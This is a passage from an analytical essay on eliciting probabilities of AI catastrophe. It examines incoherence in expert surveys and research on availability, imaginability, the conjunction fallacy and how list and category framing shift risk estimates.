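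The medians exaggerate this breach. People tend to give round numbers, and many of those near the middle chose 5% or 10%. A rise from 47% to 51% in the share of respondents giving at least 10% was therefore enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. For the same reason, the identical medians of 5% for the other two questions hide a real difference between the groups.

Some researchers may have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI. That probability can be higher than the overall risk without any contradiction. Alternatively, mentioning loss of control may have given respondents something definite to imagine.

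The breach also makes the survey harder to interpret. AI Impacts infers from the three questions that the median researcher puts the total risk from AI at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, the 10% median for loss of control would put the total at 10% or more. But one could just as well conclude that the answers about control are too high.

Another comparison in the survey shows a much larger gap. Nearly all respondents also judged the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines would exist at some point, they divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" received an average of 9%, while extinction or permanent disempowerment, which sounds no broader, received between 14.4% and 19.4%. Assuming that the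 machines will exist should, if anything, raise the first figure. The answers might still be consistent if researchers thought that less capable AI would cause much of the extinction risk, but the gap more likely arose because they had to share a fixed total among five categories. Anyone can check how many individuals contradicted themselves, because the same people answered both questions and Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers.

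The survey's forecasts of AI progress contradict each other by too much to be noise. Researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap, but they point out that people who got the occupation question had first considered several particular jobs, and that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

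### Deadlines and thresholds in the 2026 panel

The May and June 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel covered several deadlines and two very different sizes of disaster. For the larger one, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about AI killing over a tenth of humanity within five years under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

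With slow progress, the median expert gave a 2% chance of this catastrophe by 2100. To see what a constant hazard would imply for the earlier deadlines, suppose that each deadline falls at the end of the year. From mid-2026 there are then 74.5 years to the end of 2100, and a 2% risk means a 98% chance of getting through them all:

(1 − h)^74.5 = 0.98, so h = 1 − 0.98^(1/74.5) ≈ 0.00027

That is a risk of 0.027% a year. There are 4.5 years to the end of 2030 and 24.5 to the end of 2050, so the implied probabilities are

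1 − (1 − h)^4.5 ≈ 0.12% by 2030 and 1 − (1 − h)^24.5 ≈ 0.66% by 2050

The table compares these figures with the medians and repeats the calculation for rapid progress, where the hazard is 0.14% a year.

| Deadline | Slow progress: median | Slow progress: constant hazard | Rapid progress: median | Rapid progress: constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.12% | 1% | 0.63% |
| 2050 | 1% | 0.66% | 5% | 3.4% |
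| 2100 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |

All the medians are within a factor of about 1.6 of the constant-hazard figure, so these forecasts are very different from the ordinary forecasters' answers about Assad. In the slow world, the medians imply a yearly risk of about 0.02% until 2030, 0.05% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.02% afterwards. The low early risk makes some sense if AI in 2030 is still only an assistant. In the rapid world, the yearly risk is about 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% after that.

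Falling risk in later decades could mean that experts expect society to adapt. It could also come from uncertainty about whether advanced AI is dangerous, because each decade without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI is fairly safe. The expected yearly risk then falls even if the true hazard never changes.

Round figures can create such patterns, so it would be unwise to read much more into the numbers. If the rapid-progress median for 2050 had been 3% instead of 5%, the implied yearly risk would have risen after 2050 instead of falling. Each median may also come from a different expert, so perhaps no one holds that combination of probabilities. Still, if every expert's probability rises or stays level as the deadline gets later, the group's median must do the same, so a falling median would prove that at least one expert was incoherent. Some experts could be incoherent even if the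 median rises.

The panel's estimates also vary sensibly with how broadly the catastrophe is defined. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and 10% for one related to AI. The institute calculated the share of total risk that each forecaster attributed to AI, and the median expert's share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If the 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe with slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%. That leaves about five percentage points for other causes at either rate of progress, which is reassuring because the danger from an asteroid or a natural pandemic should not depend much on how fast AI improves.

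For the smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the general public 35%, against the experts' 62%. If it did happen, experts thought there was a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A constant hazard that reaches 62% in 2050 gives 20% and 31%, so these answers also respond sensibly to time. (Multiplying two medians is only a rough guide to what a typical expert believes.)

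Whether the experts respond enough to the number of deaths is much harder to judge. They gave a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity a 1% chance by 2050 with slow progress and a 5% chance with rapid progress. The institute reports the 62% for the smaller catastrophe, which kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, without a scenario, so any comparison is rough. One tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times as many as 50, and the probability is between 12 and 62 times lower. If disasters arrive independently and at a steady rate, these probabilities imply that about one in 96 of the smaller disasters would go on to kill over a tenth of humanity with slow progress, and about one in 19 with rapid progress.

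That seems high for the events most forecasters had in mind, which were mainly cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. It is more plausible if the largest catastrophes have a different origin from ordinary accidents, such as an AI system deliberately trying to kill people. The experts' numbers are coherent on either view. Testing whether the experts are neglecting scope would require asking them about intermediate thresholds, such as 10,000 or a million deaths, and checking whether their probabilities fall steadily.

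Comparisons between panels are less reliable because both the people and the definitions differ. The 2025 Delphi study also counted severe damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. Its experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Those judgments are hard to reconcile with a total probability of about 16% by 2031 for an event that needs only 50 deaths, unless damage to democracy or privacy accounts for much of the difference.

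### Why answers given together look consistent

In July 2018, an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 395 Americans how likely humans were to go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years. Everyone answered all three questions, in random order. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports median answers of 1%, 5% and 20%, which suggests that ordinary people are quite sensitive to the time frame. A commenter on the post asked whether respondents had merely scaled their answers to fit one another, and whether three separate groups, each asked about one period, would have given such different numbers.

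There is good reason to suspect that probabilities would not rise with the deadline if each person were asked about only one. Someone who has just answered 5% for 100 years can see that the answer for 500 years should be higher, even with no idea of how likely extinction is. Two people might both answer 5% to whichever question comes first. One starts with 50 years, then gives 10% for 100 years and 25% for 500. The other starts with 500 years, then gives 2% for 100 years and 1% for 50. Both people's probabilities rise with the deadline, as they should, but they differ by a factor of five at every deadline only because the questions came in a different order. If each person had answered only the first question, both would have said 5% despite the different deadlines.

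Comparison can also improve people's answers by reminding them to think about time, much as seeing several sizes side by side helped people to value them. Answers could be consistent for this reason or because people only adjusted their numbers to match. As another commenter noticed, the 2018 survey could help to distinguish these explanations because it asked its questions in random order, so people's first answers can be compared as if they came from separate groups. This works only if the website did not let people go back and change their first answers.

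Some people contradict themselves even when they see everything together. In the AI Impacts survey, each question about a future AI milestone required three pairs of years and probabilities. In 2023, 206 of 2,752 respondents gave at least one answer in which the probability fell as time passed. Grace and colleagues deleted these answers as logically impossible. Some of these respondents gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so they had probably divided the total among the periods instead of giving a running total. Deleting these answers is reasonable, but it leaves only answers that pass this test, so anyone using the data to measure coherence needs to count the deleted answers as failures.

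A better design would use both methods. Each person would first answer a single question, with a deadline and death threshold chosen at random. Three deadlines (2030, 2050 and 2100) and three thresholds (a million deaths, 10% of humanity and extinction) would make nine groups. The website would lock that answer and then show all nine questions in an empty grid, because filling in the earlier answer would encourage people to keep it and adjust their other answers to fit.

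The first answers would show how much people respond to scope without a prompt, and the grid would show whether they can give coherent probabilities once they see all the questions. Researchers could also compare each person's first answer with their answer to the same question in the grid. If people who began with 2030 lowered that estimate after seeing the later deadlines, their first answer was probably a general impression of danger. If the final grids still depended on which question people saw first, their consistency would be partly misleading. All the questions would have to use the same response format, because switching from percentages to odds can change the numbers by itself.

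The main practical difficulty is recruiting enough people. If answers varied as much as they did in the AI Impacts survey, which had 2,778 respondents in total, each group would need about 2,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between means. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 330 people per group. Means are also insensitive to changes among small probabilities, such as a fall from 1% to 0.01%, while medians can be very unstable. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* mentions two earlier surveys by Spencer Greenberg that used the same wording, each with more than 200 people, and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%. An expert panel with a few hundred members could compare two deadlines that are far apart, but it could not fill nine groups.

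Checks like these might also help researchers decide whose forecasts to trust. Mellers and colleagues cite experiments in which giving more weight to forecasters who did well on coherence tasks made the combined forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average. Those forecasts concerned events whose outcomes people could observe, so the gain may not carry over to extinction. The grid would be a poor source of weights, because it makes consistency so easy that most people would score well. Placing related questions far apart in a long survey, with unrelated ones in between, would better distinguish people who keep track of deadlines from people who only notice them when they appear side by side.

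## How ease of recall and imagination becomes a judgment of likelihood

Someone who gives extinction the same probability over ten years as over a hundred is probably reporting a general impression of danger. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that such impressions can come from availability and imaginability. Their 1973 paper, *Availability*, gives the example of guessing whether a couple will divorce. A friend who relies on availability searches her memory for similar couples, and divorce seems likely if many of them split up. If she relies on imaginability, she tries to construct a story that ends in this couple's divorce, and the more easily a plausible one comes to mind, the likelier divorce seems.

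Some events, such as extinction caused by AI, seem so unusual that the past doesn't appear to help in judging their likelihood. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to judge such events by constructing stories. In their view, people who can think of no reasonable story will consider the event impossible or very unlikely, while those who can think of many, or of a single compelling one, will consider it probable.

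Ease is usually a good guide to likelihood, because common things are easier to remember and likely things are easier to imagine. People are also good at sensing how easily examples will come to mind. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 42 people had seven seconds to look at nine letters and guess how many words they could make from them in two minutes. Across 16 such puzzles, the average guesses correlated 0.96 with the average number of words people actually made. Errors arise when something other than frequency makes examples easy to find. Because it is easier to search for words by their first letter, most of another 152 people thought that letters such as K and R appear more often as the first letter of a word than as the third, although the opposite is true.

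### The committee problem

Ten people can form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 different committees of two. Each pair leaves out eight people, who could form a committee themselves, so there are also 45 possible committees of eight. Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 Israeli high-school students to estimate numbers like these. Their later review, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), gives the median guesses as 70 committees of two and 20 committees of eight. Different students judged the two sizes, so nobody could notice that the answers should match.

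The students probably imagined a few committees and extrapolated from how easy that was. Ten people can form five separate pairs, but any two committees of eight share at least six members, which makes them hard to tell apart. Another 178 students made similar errors on a mathematically equivalent question about a bus that stops at some of ten stations. Committees and bus stops are neither frightening nor newsworthy, so these problems show clearly that ease of construction can mislead people by itself.

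The students also missed most of the possible committees of five. There are 252, more than for any other size, but the students' guesses fell steadily as the committees grew, so the median for five must have been below 70. In a related problem, people estimated the number of paths through two grids, where each path passes through one element in each row. One grid had three rows of eight and the other had nine rows of two. Each has 512 paths, since 8³ = 2⁹. The median guesses were 40 for the first grid and 18 for the second, too low by factors of about 13 and 28.

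A catastrophe that could result from many combinations of small steps resembles the long grid, and people may see only a fraction of the ways it could happen. The analogy is limited because the number of paths does not show how probable they are. A long chain of events may have thousands of variants that are all extremely unlikely.

### Judging causes of death

In the best-known study of availability and real dangers, *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge how often 41 causes of death occurred in the United States. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Availability*, on Read the Sequences, participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Students also thought tornadoes were deadlier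 than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues traced such errors to how often people hear about a cause of death and how easily they remember or imagine it. Participants who were warned about these influences still failed to correct for them.

In another famous result from the study, participants thought homicide was more common than suicide. Yudkowsky's essay states that suicide was twice as common, but in the study's own figures homicide was only 23% less common. Participants were generally poor at ranking two causes of death when neither was twice as common as the other, so this mistake alone is weak evidence for an effect of vividness.

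The newspaper that Lichtenstein and colleagues examined reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide. Many textbooks have concluded that news coverage makes people overestimate dramatic dangers. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested this claim on the original data and on the only two later studies that had measured both judgments and coverage for the same causes of death. One had 45 participants in Germany and the other 85 in Switzerland. Pachur ranked the causes separately by number of deaths, amount of coverage and participants' estimates of deaths.

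Coverage favoured dramatic causes in all three countries, but only the American participants ranked them too high. When Pachur pooled the three studies, the data favoured, by about seven to one, the hypothesis that people misjudge dramatic and undramatic causes equally. Most of the other studies Pachur found, which had measured only judgments, showed no such bias either.

Rankings can miss large errors. Someone who puts tornadoes in the right place on a list can still think they kill ten times as many people as they do. Pachur also had to use group averages, because the individual American answers were not available. Still, two of the three studies did not show the bias, so it is a poor basis for assuming that heavy coverage of AI danger must have inflated people's estimates.

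The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their judgments much better than media coverage did. People were still judging by recall, but from a more sensible sample, since cases in their own circles tracked the true death tolls at least slightly better than coverage did in the Swiss and German data, as in the American. Pachur suggests that people keep track of where their examples come from and discount those from the media.

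Nobody knows a victim of an AI catastrophe, so people who judge risks by recalling cases in their own social circles would find none and might conclude that the risk is tiny. They might instead recognise that their acquaintances are no guide here and turn to news, arguments and stories. Pachur's data cannot show which they would do, because all three studies used familiar causes of death.

### Does the feeling of ease matter?

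Tversky and Kahneman's early experiments left open whether people were judging by how easily examples came to mind or by how many they could recall. In one, people heard the names of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and afterwards thought there had been more women. The famous names may have come to mind more easily, but people could also recall about 50% more of them, so they may just have compared how many women and men they remembered. If so, availability means little more than that people base judgments on what they remember.

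Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested the two explanations against each other. Each of 40 women at a German university described six or twelve occasions when she had behaved either assertively or unassertively, then rated her own assertiveness and confidence. Twelve examples of assertive behaviour are more evidence of assertiveness than six, but they are harder to produce. The women who listed six rated themselves at 6.3 out of 10 on average, and those who listed twelve rated themselves at 5.2. Among the women who described unassertive behaviour, the pattern reversed, with average ratings of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. The women seemed to reason that if examples of a behaviour were so hard to find, it could not be typical of them.

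The result fell just short of statistical significance. A second experiment with 158 students found a significant effect of about half a point on a nine-point scale. In a third, the effect disappeared when participants had a reason to distrust the feeling of difficulty.

Later researchers applied the method to risk. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes an experiment in which Rothman and Schwarz asked people to recall either three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. Among people with no family history of the disease, those asked to recall eight felt less vulnerable than those asked to recall three.

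Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. After adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only successful experiments, they still found an average correlation of about 0.2 between the ease of the task and people's judgments. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) disputes this estimate, tracing part of it to seven data points with fewer than ten participants each. Six came from a single dissertation on 198 children, whose author analysed small subgroups separately.

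A new analysis by Replication Index covers 128 published tests, 83% of which were statistically significant. From how many barely reached significance, it estimates that only about 8% of all the tests researchers ran would have been significant. Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects reduced the average effect from 0.34 to 0.02, effectively zero. Such corrections are imprecise, and Replication Index is a blog by a prominent critic of social psychology, but large replications have also failed to find an effect. One with 1,325 Americans found no significant effect on assertiveness. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer ran four experiments, including a replication with 661 people. In three of the four, the task changed how difficult recall felt, as intended. They found no evidence that it affected ratings of confidence or assertiveness.

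The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that a feeling of ease changes judgments. Ease may still matter where people have no settled opinion. Replication Index notes that some of the strongest results concern matters such as whether a shop is expensive, which people know much less about than their own personalities. Most people's views about AI catastrophe are probably unsettled too, but the idea that ease matters more for unsettled opinions was proposed after the results were known, so it deserves little weight.

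Researchers could easily apply this method to AI by asking one group for three ways AI might kill a million people within ten years and another group for twelve, then asking both how likely such a disaster is. The second group should give a higher probability if people judge by how many ways they listed, but a lower one if they judge by how hard it was to list them.

Other studies measure how long people take to recall something. *I did it before, so I can do it again(?)* describes one by MacLeod and Campbell, who timed people as they recalled events such as a mutual romantic attraction and asked how likely a similar event was in the next six months. A link between slow recall and low expectations may be reasonable. Someone who often attracts people will recall an example quickly and has good reason to expect another. A forecaster who quickly recalls many AI security incidents may likewise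 know how common they are.

### Picturing an outcome

Experiments on imagination are closer to what a forecaster does when asked about an unprecedented disaster. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did, even though imagining the outcome gave neither group new information about the voters.

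In a second experiment, with 93 students, those who imagined a good season for a successful college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game than those who imagined a bad one. But the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined outcome gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it. Carroll took this to mean that imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely, without reasoning about its causes.

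Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported similar effects in 1982 when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe to it later. The cable result concerns persuasion as much as probability, because imagining the service may simply have made people want it.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a reprint of a 1985 article, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. For some students the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and for others they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it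 less likely.

The same instruction can therefore push estimates up or down. If a survey asks people to imagine AI causing human extinction, those who can easily picture it may raise their estimates, and those who try and fail may lower them. The average might not change, even if the instruction distorted most of the individual answers. These experiments date from the same period as the research on ease of recall and used similar methods, so they need large replications before anyone relies on the size of the effects.

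Failing to imagine a route to disaster can also be real evidence that there is none. How much it should count depends on how likely one would be to find a route if it existed. Let p be the initial probability that a route exists, and m the chance of missing a route that does exist. After a failed search, the probability that there is one is

P(route | none found) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers could use AI to disable a power grid, then tries to think of a method and fails. Her estimate should fall to 11% if she would miss a real method half of the time, but only to 19% if she would miss it 95% of the time. Someone who briefly tries and fails to think of how AI could kill everyone is much closer to the second case, particularly if the method would depend on technology that does not exist yet. People make an error of imaginability when they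 treat a poor search as if it were a good one.

### Dangers nobody has experienced

*Judgment under Uncertainty* describes how imagination can lead people to overestimate or underestimate risk. People planning an expedition judge its risk by imagining emergencies that they are not equipped to handle. If they vividly picture many difficulties, a fairly safe trip can seem extremely dangerous. They can also think a dangerous trip is safe if the real threats are hard to conceive of or don't occur to them. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the largest they needed to worry about. Their ample experience of floods made a bigger one harder to imagine.

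Experience can be misleading even when people remember it perfectly. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave people choices between simple gambles. One group read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other group pressed a button to see sample outcomes from each gamble, as many times as they liked, before choosing. The first group chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, and the second group chose as if rare outcomes were less likely.

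Small samples explain much of this. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 0.9⁷ = 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. For rarer events, even a long record is poor evidence of how likely they are. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Someone who initially thought a yearly risk of 1% and a risk of zero were equally likely should still give the 1% risk a 47% chance of being correct after ten years without a catastrophe. Years of harmless daily use may reassure people much more than this drop from 50% to 47% justifies.

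These results may not carry over directly to forecasts of AI catastrophe, because the participants chose between gambles rather than stating probabilities, and a person can say "10%" and still behave as if the risk were zero. Lichtenstein and colleagues' participants, by contrast, tended to overestimate rare causes of death. The two findings are compatible, because the survey named every cause and asked for a number, whereas people who sample a gamble may never discover that the rare outcome exists. Reading that a well-known scientist puts the risk at 10% is closer to reading a description of a gamble than to sampling it. So people who know AI only from using it may be more likely than people who follow the debate to take the risk too lightly.

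Jonathan Wiener, a scholar of law and risk regulation, extends this reasoning to whole societies in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The title adapts the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a pasture, because each gains by using more of it. Wiener argues that societies mismanage very rare, extreme dangers for different reasons. People have no experience that would bring such dangers to mind, and although many safety laws follow a shocking accident, nobody would be left to pass laws after an extinction. People also feel too little about enormous death tolls, and lawsuits and penalties cannot deter a disaster that would destroy the courts.

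Wiener's argument is about public policy, and it relies on earlier psychology rather than a new experiment. People do not always neglect risks they have never experienced. Governments pay astronomers to search for dangerous asteroids, although no asteroid has destroyed a modern city. An asteroid impact is very easy to picture, so this exception fits the idea that a clear image can partly make up for missing experience.

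### Good stories and fictional evidence

Novels and films are an obvious source of images for something that has never happened. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) warns of a "good-story bias". If fiction shapes people's sense of which futures are realistic, they will overestimate the likelihood of those that make good stories. A war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots makes a better film than humanity dying out suddenly, without warning or a struggle, but that doesn't make sudden extinction less likely. Bostrom's argument implies that fiction could make people overestimate the danger of a robot war while underestimating the danger of extinction.

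Yudkowsky makes a related argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Real events are evidence about the world because they happened in it, whereas a screenwriter chose the events in *The Terminator*, so they are not a sample of anything. Few people would say they believe the film, but Yudkowsky worries that it still sets the starting point for discussion, so that people argue about whether the future will resemble it and never consider the many futures that have nothing to do with it. Fiction might also lower people's estimates of a danger if they dismiss it because it sounds like a film.

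Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky offers an experiment. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1973 that a film about an accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely for a while, but they appealed to their readers' experience and gave no data. Pachur's analysis provides some indirect evidence against a strong effect. The Swiss study counted examples that participants remembered from films and novels as well as from news, and this combined measure did not predict their estimates of how many people die from each cause. However, participants could also draw on deaths among people they knew, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe.

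### Two predictions about AI

The research on imaginability leads to two predictions. People will overestimate the likelihood of routes to AI catastrophe that they can easily picture, such as a robot uprising or a cyberattack that blacks out a country. They will underestimate the likelihood of routes they have no picture of, such as a slow, irreversible transfer of decisions to AI systems, or a mechanism nobody has thought of yet.

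These predictions are consistent with total estimates that are either too high or too low. Suppose six mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 1%, for a total of 6%. A forecaster who gives the vivid route 3% and each of the others 0.2% arrives at 4%, which is too low. If she gives the vivid route 8% instead, she arrives at 9%, which is too high. Whether the total is too high or too low depends on the true probability of the routes forecasters do not picture, which they find hardest to judge.

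A vivid scenario may also keep people from thinking of others. Tversky and Kahneman expected this because people find it hard to reinterpret a situation. They also expected people to imagine simple scenarios in which most things stay the same. A chess player, for example, may plan several clever moves while assuming that the opponent will carry on as before. A forecaster will probably overestimate the danger from AI if they picture a system plotting against a passive society, and underestimate it if they picture engineers improving their safeguards against a system that never adapts.

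People may give high probabilities to scenarios they find easy to imagine because likely events tend to be easier to imagine, so that pattern alone would not support either prediction. Researchers could describe the same route to catastrophe to everyone and show half of them an illustration that adds no information about how likely it is. If that half gave higher estimates than the rest, the illustration would be the cause. Adding written details would be a less clean test, because each detail also narrows the event and should make it less likely.

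## How detailed stories, lists and categories change probabilities

"Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills a million people by 2036" cannot be more likely than "AI kills a million people by 2036", because the second prediction would be true however AI caused the deaths. Yet the detailed prediction is easier to picture, so people who rely on imaginability may find it more probable. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

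### The invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters in July 1982, at a congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. Another group judged how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two superpowers were to suspend relations. The average answer (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together. The forecasters gave the narrower event more than three times the probability of the broader one.

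They also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, but gave 0.36% to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a similar experiment with 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood that drowned over 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* rules out the possibility that people who read only about a suspension took it to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each group saw just one statement and had no invasion to exclude. It is harder to rule out that the longer statement taught people something. A forecaster who had not thought of an invasion learned of a plausible cause and could reasonably raise her estimate. On this view nobody reasoned badly, but the forecasters who saw the short statement failed to think of an invasion even though Poland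 was under martial law at the time. Either way, at least one group's average was wrong, and we cannot tell from the experiment which.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. If an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension of diplomatic relations 30% of the time, the chance of both is 0.3%. A forecaster who starts from the 30% may not adjust down far enough.

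They found that a detail raises estimates most when it explains the outcome, is fairly likely itself and would not have come to mind unprompted. In one experiment, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. The effect for oil was smaller, probably because everyone can think of a price rise as a reason to use less oil. If the same holds for AI, mentioning a cyberattack will add little to the estimate of someone who already has cyberattacks in mind, while mentioning an unfamiliar but plausible route to catastrophe could add a lot.

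The fallacy does not appear with every story. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated a later test of it with 1,032 people, using descriptions of two fictional characters, Linda and James. They found the fallacy for Linda but not for James. It can also be less common when people have to consider the parts of a statement. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of students estimated that more men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all. Among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55, the figure was 31%.

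### Why a list seems likelier than its summary

A list of the ways AI might kill a million people differs from a detailed story, because it leaves the event exactly as broad as before. The probability should stay the same, but it tends to rise. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained this with support theory, which they published in 1994. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If exactly one of the hypotheses A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is

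P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s is support, or how strong the evidence for a hypothesis seems to someone reading its description. If "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 19, the judged probability of AI catastrophe is 1/20, or 5%.

Now suppose that A consists of A₁ and A₂, which cannot both happen. Support theory, in its later form, holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

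The left-hand inequality is the unpacking effect. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes those they had already considered more vivid. The right-hand inequality means that the parts gain still more support when people judge each one separately. If a question mentions engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids and all other causes, and this raises the support for catastrophe from 1 to 2, the judged probability rises from 5% to 2/21, or 9.5%.

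The same mechanism can lower an estimate. A question that listed ways humanity might avoid catastrophe, such as better safeguards, strict regulation or slow progress, might double the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 38, which would lower the probability of catastrophe to 1/39, or 2.6%. Questionnaires about AI risk usually list dangers rather than ways to avoid them, so the effect probably raises their estimates. The higher estimate may still be better if the list reminds people of a danger they should have considered.

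The formula always gives probabilities that add up to 100% when there are only two hypotheses, but it may not when there are three or more. Suppose three outcomes each have a support of 1, but when people judge one of them and think of the other two only as "anything else", those two together have a support of 1.5 instead of 2. Each outcome then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the total is 120%.

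Philip Tetlock ran scenario exercises with political experts, like those companies and governments use to make people consider futures they would otherwise ignore. The experts imagined different futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might or might not secede. As they worked through more scenarios in more detail, they found more of them plausible, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The experts who drew on many different ideas were the most susceptible, although they had been the better forecasters in Tetlock's other tests. A workshop that takes AI researchers through one disaster after another could have the same effect, particularly if nobody asks them to add up their answers.

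### What people miss when a list is incomplete

Lists also lead people to neglect whatever a list omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. It had branches for reasons a car might not start, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and one for all other problems. People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch.

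Some participants saw a tree of reasons a car might not start, with several of the main branches removed. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have grown by the full share of the removed branches. It grew far too little, and participants gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics barely noticed the gaps either, though they knew what else can stop a car from starting.

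*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reviews three explanations for this. The causes on the diagram come to mind more easily, people may be unsure which branch a problem belongs to, and they may assume that the experimenter has listed everything important. The paper reports five studies and concludes that these explanations are not enough. People also seem to start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

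### The pull towards equal shares

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models partition dependence as a mixture of equal shares and the person's own evidence. In a simple version,

P = w(1/n) + (1 − w)p

Here n is the number of categories, p is the probability a person would give on the evidence alone, and w is the weight given to the equal share, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (only the equal share counts).

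Suppose an expert believes that a catastrophe has a 2% chance. A form offers her five levels of harm, of which "catastrophic" is the highest, and her w is 0.5. Her answer will be

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

If the designers split the top level in two, for example at 100 million deaths, there are six levels and two of them are catastrophic. Their equal share is 2/6, so she now gives them a total of

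0.5 × 33.3% + 0.5 × 2% = 17.7%

Her answer has risen from 2% to 11% to almost 18%, although she has learned nothing about AI. This differs from the unpacking effect, which depends on a list bringing something new to mind, because adding a dividing line at 100 million deaths doesn't make her think of new ways people could die.

Wording alone can change the number of categories that people have in mind. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the next week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. On questions of this type, 49% of people who saw the second kind of wording gave exactly the equal share for the longer list (one in seven for the Sunday question), compared with 19% of those who saw the first. In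 another of their experiments, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job applicant's chances. The median was 40% with one wording and 23% with the other, so wording still had an effect when people had some relevant information.

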